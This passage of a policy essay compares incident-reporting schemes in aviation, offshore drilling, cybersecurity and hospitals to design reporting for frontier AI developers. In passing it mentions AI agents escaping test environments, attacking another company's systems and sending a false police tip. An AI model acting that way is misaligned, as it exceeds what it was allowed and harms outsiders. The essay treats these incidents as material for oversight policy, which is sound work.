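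These rules serve governments better than airlines. An authority that spots a danger must alert other authorities that may need to act, but an airline generally has to request information, which it can't do for a danger it has never heard of. A contact point may agree to send the airline anonymised information regularly, but doesn't have to. If the aim is to warn AI developers, the law should require the shared body to alert them without waiting for a request.

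The regulation bars authorities and companies from using reports to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. The request form also rules out commercial purposes, so a manufacturer couldn't use a competitor's failures in its advertising. Recipients can't pass the information on without written consent.

Article 16 adds protection for the people involved. An employer may not penalise staff because of what they reported. Nobody may use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the person who wrote it or anyone it mentions. Authorities also may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent infringement that they know about only because someone reported it. Each country designates a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks these rules.

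The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law still applies, and authorities can take any action that safety requires, such as grounding an aircraft. Each country must arrange in advance how its aviation authorities and its justice system will balance prosecution against the need for reports.

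The airline must act on what it learns and regularly tell its staff about the follow-up, but the pilot has no right to a personal reply. The authority monitors the airline's response and must ensure that the airline does more if that response is inadequate.

### NASA and limited immunity

In the EU, the authority that reads a pilot's report may also regulate her airline, because countries don't have to choose an independent body to receive reports. The United States instead has NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

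Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who responded in CircleID to the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange, describes using the system after he flew through the corner of controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. He reported the mistake to NASA, which protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

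That immunity has two parts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in enforcement. If the FAA learns about the violation in another way, for instance from radar, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't suggest that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
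- The FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

A pilot's proof of having filed a report is the strip of the reporting form that carries their name. NASA analysts can use the strip to call the pilot with questions. They then stamp it with the date and send it back as a receipt, so NASA no longer has the name. But NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

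A ten-day deadline would suit AI companies only if it began when they noticed the incident or should have noticed it. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. Without the words "should have noticed", a company could extend its deadline by not reading its logs.

### SafeOCS and compulsory confidential reports

Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, but compulsory reports can also go to a body other than the enforcer. SafeOCS, a reporting scheme for the US offshore oil and gas industry, receives compulsory reports of some equipment failures in this way.

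After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the offshore regulator tightened its rules on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well when oil or gas surges up it. An operator must notify the manufacturer and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics within 30 days of discovering certain failures in this equipment, and start investigating within 90 days of the failure. The manufacturer may be able to fix the design. The regulator chose the bureau, which has no power over oil companies, to receive these reports.

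A federal confidentiality law lets the Bureau use the reports only for statistics. It can't show anyone, including the offshore regulator, a report that identifies the operator unless the operator consents. An employee who leaks such a report can go to prison for up to five years. The Bureau publishes combined findings. SafeOCS also accepts voluntary reports of near misses.

However, the regulator can't see from these data which operator keeps having failures. It may also have trouble catching operators that don't report, because the agency that knows who has reported can't share that information with it. Offshore companies must still report deaths, serious injuries, fires and other major accidents directly to the regulator. An AI law could divide reports in the same way, sending severe incidents to a regulator and harmless escapes such as Larch's to a statistical agency.

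Who should receive the details of a report depends on who could act on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could deal with risks uncovered by a system for reporting AI harms. A medical regulator, for example, could restrict a diagnostic tool that keeps missing tumours, but only if it receives reports that identify the tool rather than just a national total.

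### Two American cybersecurity laws

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and a later reporting law called CIRCIA let government agencies receive reports directly but restrict what the agencies can do with them.

The 2015 Act covers voluntary sharing and provides protections related to liability, disclosure, privilege and regulatory use, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Nobody can successfully sue a company merely for sharing information in the way the Act prescribes. The public can't obtain the information through a freedom-of-information request, and the company doesn't lose legal privilege by sharing it. Agencies can't use it to take enforcement action over the company's lawful activities, though they can use it when writing new cybersecurity rules. The Act doesn't require a company that receives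 a warning to do anything about it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

These protections apply only to signs of cyber threats and ways of defending against them, and the company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Larch could probably share the flaw in the supplier's checkout under the Act. Its discovery that agents look for a live website when a mock one fails would be harder to bring under the Act, because nobody was attacking anything.

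The Act's other weakness is that it keeps expiring. Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The renewal signed in February 2026 applied retroactively from the original expiry in September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had kept sharing in the meantime, but they couldn't have been sure the renewal would be retroactive.

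The latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun floor debate on the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to approve a new sharing programme that relies on such a short extension.

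The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will generally require companies in 16 sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

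These duties aren't in force yet. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

CIRCIA protects a company's report but not the facts behind it. Nobody can use the report, or a document the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court, but the other side in a lawsuit can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails. Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they have only because the company reported it to CISA.

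A company that doesn't report risks losing much of this protection. CISA can subpoena the missing information, and if it finds possible grounds for enforcement or prosecution in the response, it can send the response to a regulator or the Attorney General. This gives companies a reason to report on time even if they don't expect a fine for being late.

CIRCIA also requires CISA to share reports with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. If a report concerns a continuing threat, CISA must quickly send anonymised warnings to the organisations that need them. An AI law could use a similar clause to require warnings to other developers. But CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers the incident to report it. In the Hugging Face breach, that would be Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, although only OpenAI could explain why its agents had attacked.

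### One filing, several readers

Companies often have to report the same facts to several authorities. "Report once" rules spare them from reporting to each one separately. Under CIRCIA, a company that has reported to another federal agency may not have to report again if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

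In the EU, the Commission proposed a single entry point where companies could file reports required by several laws, including the GDPR and the cybersecurity rules for essential services and finance. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the entry point. Member state governments want a national entry point in each country instead, supported by an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times. A company that operates in ten countries would benefit less from this version, unless the planned rules on cross-border reports work well.

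According to Lewis Silkin, the governments would also give companies up to 96 hours to report a personal data breach, and require a report only if the breach is likely to put people at high risk. None of this is settled, and Parliament is not expected to agree its own position until February, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

Suppose hackers exploit a flaw in Larch's agent and steal Austrian customers' payment details. Larch files one report, and the entry point sends it to the cybersecurity authority, the data-protection authority and, if Larch also runs a regulated payment service, the financial supervisor. The cybersecurity authority may want a frank account of what failed so that it can warn others, but the data-protection authority can use the same account to fine Larch.

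A single entry point needn't expose Larch to more risk than three separate reports would, as long as each authority receives only the answers its own law entitles it to. A combined form that sends every answer to everyone would add risk. The entry point should therefore separate the answers by recipient, attach any use limits, and record who opened the report. Unless the law also names a shared body as a recipient, the entry point will only save paperwork, and other developers won't learn from the report.

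### Do the protections shield negligent companies?

A company could knowingly run a test with an unreliable network filter, then report promptly to avoid a fine. The people it harmed would have to prove their case without the most candid account of what went wrong. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI providers, especially after the containment failures of summer 2026.

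Defenders of protection can reply that people might never give a candid account without it. If Larch's engineer keeps quiet, the supplier still can't read her explanation, and other developers don't get the warning. This reply is convincing for incidents that outsiders would never discover. It is much weaker for a death or a public break-in, because investigators would have most of the facts anyway and granting immunity would mean giving up a penalty for little new information.

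The existing schemes limit their protection in these ways:

| Scheme | Crimes | Serious carelessness | Facts from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | National criminal law still applies | No protection for wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk | Authorities can act on an infringement they learned about elsewhere |
| ASRS | Excluded | No immunity for deliberate violations or lack of competence | The FAA can record a violation but waives the penalty if the conditions hold |
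| 2015 Act | Government can use shared information against certain serious crimes | The Act protects the sharing, not the careless conduct | Usable |
| CIRCIA | Government can use reports to prosecute crimes connected with the incident | The act protects the report, not the careless conduct | Ordinary company records stay available to courts |

If the protection covered facts available from other sources, a company could put every damaging fact into a report and claim that nobody may use it. But excluding those facts doesn't settle whether investigators may use evidence they found because of a report. The FAA can't use information derived from a report to NASA. CIRCIA gives companies less protection, since a plaintiff can still obtain the original logs. For AI, fears of being sued mostly concern the engineer's explanation, so a law could keep that explanation out of court while requiring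 Larch to preserve the log and produce it if the supplier sues.

Limits for gross negligence are harder to apply because someone judges the conduct afterwards. When the engineer decides whether to report, she can't be sure how a tribunal will describe a forgotten filter. The EU aviation wording helps because it sets a high bar that an ordinary lapse clearly would not reach. If a law withheld protection for any "unreasonable" conduct, she wouldn't know whether it protected her.

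### Immunity for pilots and for AI companies

Pilots already have an excellent reason to be careful, because a crash could kill them too. Waiving fines for inadvertent mistakes is therefore unlikely to make flying much more dangerous. But when an AI company's agent escapes, most of the harm may fall on other people, and the cause may be a business decision, such as running a test before the safeguards were ready.

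Pilots also gain more from immunity than AI companies do, because controllers may already have seen a pilot's mistake, whereas an AI company can often expect that nobody will notice its own. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the fine for an escape is $1m and the regulator would discover one in five unreported escapes. A company that stays silent would then pay $200,000 on average. Suppose also that a $100,000 safeguard would prevent the escape.

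| Fine for a company that reports | Does it report an escape? | Do fines justify the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | No, because silence costs $200,000 on average | Yes |
| $0 | Yes | No |
| $150,000 | Yes | Yes |

Full immunity brings in the report but removes the financial pressure to prevent the next escape. A reduced fine does both jobs here, because it is lower than the expected cost of silence and higher than the cost of the safeguard. (The company may of course have other reasons to buy the safeguard, such as its reputation or compensation it would owe to victims.)

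If the regulator would discover only one escape in twenty, staying silent costs a company $50,000 on average. A fine low enough to persuade the company to report would then be too low to justify paying for the safeguard. The law could solve this with a heavier penalty for concealment. If a company that hid an escape had to pay $4m, silence would again cost $200,000 on average, and the reduced fine of $150,000 would work. Audits and whistleblowers would also help by making discovery more likely.

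American aviation already treats airlines differently from pilots who report to NASA. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can avoid a fine for a violation if it reports it promptly, before the agency finds out in another way. The violation must be inadvertent and must not raise doubts about whether the airline is fit to operate. The airline must also stop the violation immediately and make a repair that the FAA accepts. This is a better model for Larch than the pilots' immunity, because Larch would have to fix its test environment as well as admit what happened.

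Larch's engineer has much more in common with the pilot. She made an honest mistake, she could lose her job over it, and she knows something that would help others avoid it. Even if Larch has to pay a fine, a law could protect her from dismissal or discipline for what she reported, except in cases of deliberate or extreme misconduct. Outside testers may also need a safe harbour, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend, because finding a flaw can involve breaking a developer's terms of use. The engineer should also be able to report directly to the shared body, since a company that expects a fine may prefer her to say nothing.

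## Testing whether passing on incident reports reduces voluntary reporting

Larch's engineer may report less to the shared body, or nothing at all, if a regulator will also read her report. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same prediction about companies, saying they "will rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing forum exposes them to regulatory duties. It gives no data for this in its brief.

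"Limit" can mean fewer reports or less detailed ones. Larch might still tell other developers that its agent left the mock website, but omit that somebody had switched off the network filter. Counting reports would not reveal that omission.

Sharing an incident also leaves a dated record that the company had discovered it. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident whether or not it has told anyone else, and a regulator could use that record to show that the company's report was late. A company that wasn't sure whether an incident had to be reported might prefer not to create the record.

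### Three premises

The prediction holds only if reporters foresee the forwarding, expect it to harm them, and have a choice about reporting.

Forwarding can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. If reporting began to fall months before anyone announced the forwarding, or if most engineers didn't know where their reports went, the fall must have another cause. A short staff survey and the announcement date would help to check this.

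People can expect far more punishment for reporting than they would actually receive. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason writes that aviation organisations seem to judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events culpable. In principle, then, most people can report safely. But *EATM Safety Data Reporting* (2022) describes growing concern in European air traffic management that the courts make people more afraid of being sanctioned for reporting, especially if they were partly responsible for the incident.

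Fear is only one reason people don't report incidents. *Analysis of Patient Safety Incident reporting system* reports a survey of critical-care nurses in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 35 of whom had never used their hospital's reporting system. Of these, 17 cited fear, 10 said nobody reacted to reports, and 8 were too busy. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* describes an interview study in which family-practice staff in London also cited a lack of time and saw few benefits in reporting. Forwarding reports might even encourage people who think nobody acts on them, if the new recipient does act. The premise that forwarding reduces reporting would fail if the number of reports held steady after they began going to a body that could punish the reporter, or if people feared being caught not reporting more than they feared the new recipient.

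AI developers have another reason to expect their reports to be used against them. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled the precise goal of incident reporting for AI agents. A report could document an event, help engineers reproduce it, or supply evidence for an audit or a liability claim. A company that doesn't know which purpose its report will serve may write it as if it will be used in court.

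A legal duty reduces a reporter's choice but rarely removes it, since someone still has to notice the event and decide that it qualifies. New Zealand's aviation reporting is compulsory, yet its regulator still wanted people to get over their fear of it when "considering whether or not to report". The reporter's choice matters little where outsiders see nearly everything. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Those reports come from several sources, including air traffic staff, so a collision may be recorded even if the pilot doesn't report it. Outsiders don't see most of what happens inside an AI developer's test environment.

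### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose a shared body expects 120 voluntary reports next year. A new law then requires companies to report severe incidents to a regulator, which forwards the reports to the body, and only 60 voluntary reports arrive. Deterrence accounts for only 10 of the 60 missing reports. The other 50 came through the mandatory channel instead, which is substitution. The law also brings in 30 reports that nobody would have sent voluntarily, so the total rises to 140.

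The same totals could hide a much worse result:

| | Little deterrence | Heavy deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected voluntary reports | 120 | 120 |
| Still sent voluntarily | 60 | 60 |
| Moved to the mandatory channel | 50 | 10 |
| Never written | 10 | 50 |
| Newly compelled | 30 | 70 |
| Total in the mandatory channel | 80 | 80 |
| All reports | 140 | 140 |

In both cases the shared body receives 60 voluntary reports and 80 mandatory ones, for a total of 140, so it cannot tell from these counts which case it is in. A higher total also does not prove that the body has learned more, because the newly compelled reports might be two-line notices from lawyers, while the lost ones might have been candid explanations from engineers.

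Reports of near misses that the duty doesn't cover are more informative. They can't shift to a mandatory channel, so a fall in their number means either deterrence or fewer near misses. Companies exempt from the law can serve as a comparison. If near-miss reports fall only at the companies under the duty, deterrence becomes a more likely explanation.

Seasonal peaks in reporting can also distort before-and-after comparisons. Reports to England's national system peaked every May and November, around the cut-off dates for two regular publications, according to NHS England's *NaPSIR workbook commentary* (2020). A scheme that began forwarding reports in December and compared that month with November would find an apparent deterrent effect even if forwarding had deterred nobody.

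### Estimating the events that nobody reported

To tell whether few reports mean few events or under-reporting, a scheme needs an estimate of how many events happened. Two sources that record some of the same events can provide one. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, return them to the lake, and make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

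For incidents, let n1 be the number in one source, n2 the number in the other and m the number in both. The estimated total is:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The added ones reduce the bias that small numbers cause.

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) provides suitable figures, although it does not include this calculation. The researchers sampled 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital from January to May 2004. Nurses screened the patients' notes against 18 criteria, such as an unexpected death or a fall, and doctors judged the cases the nurses flagged. The researchers then searched the hospital's reporting system for incidents from the same admissions. The notes revealed 303 incidents and the reporting system 54, with 33 in both.

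The formula gives 304 × 55 / 34 − 1, or about 491 incidents. The two sources together contained 324, so by this estimate they missed about 167. But the estimate is too crude, because the method assumes that every event has some chance of appearing in each source, and the hospital didn't expect staff to report everything in the notes. The reporting system contained none of the 127 unplanned readmissions and similar events, and none of the 44 infections.

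The published counts have a problem as well. The three groups of incidents in the study add up to 310, not 324, and the missing 14 are all on the case-note side. The group that staff were always supposed to report does add up, so it is the better one to use:

| Incidents | In the notes | In the reports | In both | Estimated total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 303 | 54 | 33 | 491 | 11% |
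| Those staff were always supposed to report | 118 | 54 | 33 | 192 | 28% |
| Falls | 48 | 29 | 25 | 56 | 52% |
| Drug problems | 19 | 7 | 2 | 52 | 13% |

By this estimate, staff reported just over a quarter of the incidents they were supposed to report. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total of 192 is roughly 158 to 225. The estimate for drug problems is much less reliable because it depends on only two incidents that appeared in both sources.

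The reporting system also recorded only 6 of the 136 incidents that harmed a patient. This was in 2004, six years before English hospitals had to report serious incidents to a regulator. So a low reporting rate after a duty begins does not prove that the duty caused it.

The method also assumes that the sources are independent. If a dramatic incident is more likely both to enter the notes and to prompt a report, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The two sources must also cover the same kinds of event and have records that can be matched. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, tried linking its national reporting system to a separate database of serious incidents. According to its *NRLS official statistics publications* (2021), the two differed too much in scope to give a reliable estimate.

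An AI scheme could plan its second source in advance by having auditors examine a random sample of the companies' agent logs. Suppose that in the year before forwarding begins, companies report 60 incidents and auditors find 50, with 24 in both. The formula gives a total of about 123. The next year, companies report 40 and auditors again find 50, but only 16 appear in both, so the total is about 122. The estimated number of incidents has hardly changed, but the share that companies report has dropped from 49% to 33%. Without the audit, the shared body might have mistaken the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

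For this test, a report through either channel should count as reported. Otherwise, substitution would look like deterrence again.

### Denmark before and after 2001

In the 1990s, Danish airlines and pilots sent incident reports to the aviation authority, but the law neither kept the reports from the press nor protected the people who wrote them from prosecution. In 1997, the freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal their contents. Airlines complained, and the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). The accident investigators also stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

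This is the best evidence for the Forum's prediction, but it is weak. Christensen, a director at the authority, doesn't give the number of reports or flights in either year, and a comparison of two years can't rule out other causes. The evidence also concerns public access, since the regulator had been receiving the reports all along and the 1997 change let the public read them too.

The Danish parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out the terms. Pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports must report, and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Breaking the reporter's confidentiality is an offence.

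Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. The 15 earlier reports appear to have covered only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of those under the new law, so reporting of comparable events rose roughly threefold rather than 65-fold. The other reports presumably covered events such as departures from procedure and equipment failures, which the authority had rarely heard about before.

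Pilots also reported more. Flight reports rose by more than 75% over the first two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about a quarter of them from air traffic control.

The increase lasted beyond any initial enthusiasm. The authority had received 20,722 reports by late March 2007, an average of 308 a month, compared with 301 a month in 2002. In July 2005 Denmark implemented an EU directive requiring member states to exchange information from their national databases. Reporting could have fallen modestly after that without showing in the average, but it is unlikely to have halved, because no month since 2001 had more than 444 reports.

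These figures show that people may report more under a compulsory scheme whose reports go to a regulator. They don't show which part of the law was responsible, because the duty, the fines and the protection took effect at the same time. The air traffic control company also wrote to every controller, held briefings and set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists.

The law gave people another reason to report. If a controller's mistake brought two aircraft too close together, the pilot had to report it. The controller was protected only if he reported it too, so staying silent was risky because the pilot might report it. An AI law could create a similar incentive by letting Larch's supplier report the stray orders and protecting Larch only if it had reported them as well.

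Even in Denmark, a fall in reports can be hard to interpret. Reports of private aircraft entering a runway by mistake rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen sees gradual improvement, which may be right, since the problem was mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. But private pilots may also have tired of filling in forms. A second source, such as the control tower's own records, could have helped settle the question.

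### English hospitals after April 2010

England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) began in 2003 as a voluntary scheme for learning from mistakes in healthcare. From 1 April 2010, National Health Service hospitals and other services had to report certain deaths and other serious incidents to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects them. They could do so by reporting to the NRLS, which passed the reports on. Reporting most other incidents remained voluntary.

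This is close to the arrangement the Forum warns about, because reports made to a scheme meant for learning began to reach an enforcer. If staff or managers had reacted as the Forum predicts, voluntary reports should have fallen.

The figures below come from Digital Health's *Better reporting drives incident numbers* (2009) and three articles in Clinical Services Journal: *More Trusts report patient safety incidents*, *Small increase in patient safety incidents* and *NPSA publishes patient safety data*. The first total and the last figure for severe harm are estimates from published percentages.

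| When the incidents occurred | All reports | Severe harm or death |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 to March 2009 | 440,000 to 520,000 | More than 5,700 |
| April to September 2009 | 546,588 | 3,572 |
| October 2009 to March 2010 | 569,165 | 3,509 |
| April to September 2010, after the duty began | 547,879 | About 4,400 |
| October 2010 to March 2011 | 565,153 | Not given |

Reports rose by 0.2% in the first half-year under the duty and fell by 0.7% in the second, compared with the same months a year earlier. Reports for the winter before the duty had been at least 9% higher than a year earlier, so growth stopped in the year that forwarding began. The duty may have discouraged some reports.

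Other explanations are possible. Almost every hospital organisation was already taking part by early 2010, so newcomers could no longer add much to the total. The government also announced in July 2010 that it would abolish the agency that ran the system. Small changes in these counts mean little because late reports keep arriving. Two of the articles give increases of 4% and 8.5% over the previous half-year, but the published totals imply a fall of 4% and a rise of 3%.

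The mix of reports gives a better test, because reporting incidents that did little or no harm remained voluntary. If staff had begun reporting only what the law required, these incidents would have become a smaller share of the total. They made up 92.5% of reports in the winter of 2008–09 and about 93% in the first six months under the duty. In a later period, they still made up about 93% of some 612,000 reports (NHS England, 2012).

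The number of reports then kept growing. Reports for April to September 2013 were up 8.9% on a year before, according to NHS England's *Six-monthly patient safety incident data shows incident reporting in the NHS continues* (2014), and the increase for the next half-year was 12.8%, according to its *Patient safety incident reporting continues to improve* (2014). If the forwarding did deter people from reporting in 2010, the effect was too small or too brief to stop this growth.

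The duty may also have brought in more serious cases. Reports of severe harm or death rose by between 15% and 30% from the summer of 2009 to the summer of 2010. But they had dropped sharply before the duty, and in The Independent's *NHS cuts patient death rate* a spokesman for the agency couldn't say whether the fall pointed to a problem with the data. Later counts are also hard to compare, because from October 2011 the system included suicides among people who had received relevant care. The deaths reported by mental health services rose from 474 to 806. In its guidance notes, NHS England warns readers to check for such rule changes before they interpret a trend.

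Hospitals also had reasons to report incidents. The regulator's chief executive, Cynthia Bower, warned before the duty began that organisations that didn't report "could face enforcement action". The regulator also treats a willingness to report as a sign of safety, so a hospital manager who wanted to impress inspectors had a reason to encourage reports, even trivial ones. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a hospital's reporting rate indicates how safe it is, because regulators were using the data that way.

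Family practices in England reported less than hospitals, recording only 8,383 incidents in the year to September 2017, about one per practice. They had the same national system and regulator as hospitals, so forwarding is a poor explanation for the difference. It seems more likely that doctors lacked time and saw no benefit from reporting.

### European aviation since 2015

Since 15 November 2015, the EU's aviation regulation has required companies to forward voluntary reports that suggest a safety risk. It is potentially the largest test of whether forwarding reduces voluntary reporting, but a poor one, because a new list of compulsory reports and stronger protection for reporters took effect on the same day. Any of the three changes could explain a rise in total reports since then, and they applied in every member state, which leaves none for comparison. The pandemic also sharply reduced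 flights in 2020, so any count after that has to be measured per flight.

The regulation allows a better test, because member states can choose to demand every voluntary report. Researchers could compare the number of voluntary reports per flight in states that did so and states that didn't, before and after each state made its choice. If forwarding itself discourages staff from reporting, the rate should fall in the states that demand every report. The study would still have to account for any differences between the two groups of states in their airlines, courts and attitudes to blame.

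Researchers could also look at how airlines classify reports. An airline that wanted to keep a report from the authority could classify it as showing no potential risk. If the share of "no risk" reports rose after November 2015 while the reported events looked much the same, airlines would be withholding information even if their pilots were reporting as often as before. An AI scheme with a threshold for forwarding would face the same problem.

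### What the courts assumed

American courts have had to predict how people react to exposure, usually without any figures. The case closest to the Forum's situation involved the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the reactor operators' membership body. The institute voluntarily gave some of its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the Commission wouldn't publish them. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

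In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, holding that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. Critical Mass, the group seeking the reports, had argued that disclosure wouldn't cut off the supply because the Commission could order operators to hand them over. The court protected the reports because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had in fact provided them voluntarily. It said it was "a matter of common sense" that breaking such a confidence would make it harder to get information in future.

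That may well be true, but it rests on common sense rather than measurement. The institute's members also kept reporting to it while it was already passing reports to the regulator, which is evidence against a broad version of the Forum's prediction. The objection was to the public reading the reports.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked for data on how much food-stamp money individual shops received. The Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The ruling makes it easier for agencies to keep compulsory reports from the public too, so an AI scheme doesn't have to be voluntary to offer that protection. But the ruling concerns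 requests from the public, and it doesn't stop one agency from passing a report to another that can impose a fine.

Lawsuits can also expose voluntary safety reports. In August 2006 a Comair flight took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. Their families' lawyers wanted the reports that Comair's pilots had filed under a voluntary programme shared by the airline, the union and the regulator. Comair argued that pilots would stop reporting if lawyers could read their reports. In 2008 the federal court refused to recognise a privilege for the reports, because Congress had restricted what the regulator could disclose but hadn't shielded an airline's own copies from lawsuits.

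In 1997, another federal court had reached the opposite decision in litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. It gave pilots' reports under a similar programme a limited privilege because it thought pilots would otherwise be less candid. Both courts considered this prediction about the same kind of report, but neither had a study of what pilots do after a court exposes their reports. A researcher could have compared Comair's reports per flight with those of other airlines before and after the 2008 ruling.

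Florida is a similar missed opportunity. In 2004 its voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients the right to see hospital records about "adverse medical incidents". The following year, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which encourages hospitals to send reports to specialist safety organisations and makes material prepared for that purpose privileged. A hospital in Jacksonville relied on the federal act to withhold incident reports from the family of a woman who had suffered a severe brain injury.

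The Florida Supreme Court ruled against the hospital in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Florida law already required hospitals to keep the disputed records, so they weren't privileged merely because the hospital had also placed them in its confidential system. Under an AI scheme, a state duty to record incidents could likewise expose a document that a company thought it was sharing in confidence, so the law should say which documents are open and which are protected.

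Hospitals warned that Florida's Amendment 7 would discourage candid reporting. A comparison of reporting in Florida and neighbouring states before and after November 2004 would have tested this, with reviews of patients' notes as a second source. The court had to interpret two statutes, which it could do without knowing whether the hospitals were right.

### Which form of the claim the evidence supports

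The evidence supports a narrow form of the claim, that people report less when no rule stops a new reader from publishing their reports or using them as grounds for punishment. The halving of Danish reports after 1997 and the silence of the nurses who were afraid to report both fit this. The Danish figure is limited evidence because it comes from one agency's presentation, but the mechanism is plausible and nothing in the other cases contradicts it.

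There is much less support for the broader claim that sending reports to a regulator reduces voluntary reporting whatever the protections. Danish reports rose under a compulsory scheme that a regulator ran, and English hospitals provide at most one year of ambiguous evidence for the claim. Compulsion by itself doesn't seem to discourage reporting either.

Neither finding transfers neatly to frontier AI. The Danish and English reports came mostly from thousands of individual staff, who each decided for themselves whether to report. The Forum has six members, and one cautious legal department could stop everything a member shares. Companies may also respond to protection more readily than nurses do, since they can afford lawyers to read the statute. Nobody has measured how competing developers behave once the findings they exchange also go to a regulator, so the Forum's prediction remains untested.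 It would be reasonable to go ahead with forwarding, with strong limits on how the information is used, and to watch closely for a drop in sharing.

A scheme should begin collecting figures at least a year before the first report goes to a new recipient, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards. These signs would be the most useful:

1. *The share of audited incidents that companies had already reported.* This is the most direct measure. If auditors find 50 incidents in a random sample of logs and companies had reported 24 of them before forwarding and 16 afterwards, reporting has worsened, whatever the totals say.
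2. *Near-miss reports per thousand hours of agent operation.* These have no mandatory channel to move to. The scheme should track each company separately, because one company's withdrawal can disappear in an industry total.
3. *What the reports contain.* Reviewers who don't know the date of a report could score whether it names a cause, describes the failed safeguard and admits a human mistake. A fall in these scores would reveal the thin reports that a count misses.
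4. *Classification just below the threshold.* A sudden rise in incidents that companies label as too minor to forward suggests that they are managing the label.
5. *Who writes and how quickly.* If engineers used to write within two days and lawyers now write after three weeks, the company has become more guarded.

Small numbers of reports will limit what these tests can show. If 60 voluntary reports arrive in one half-year and 50 in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 30 would be hard to explain that way. With so few developers, it might take two or three years to detect a modest effect.

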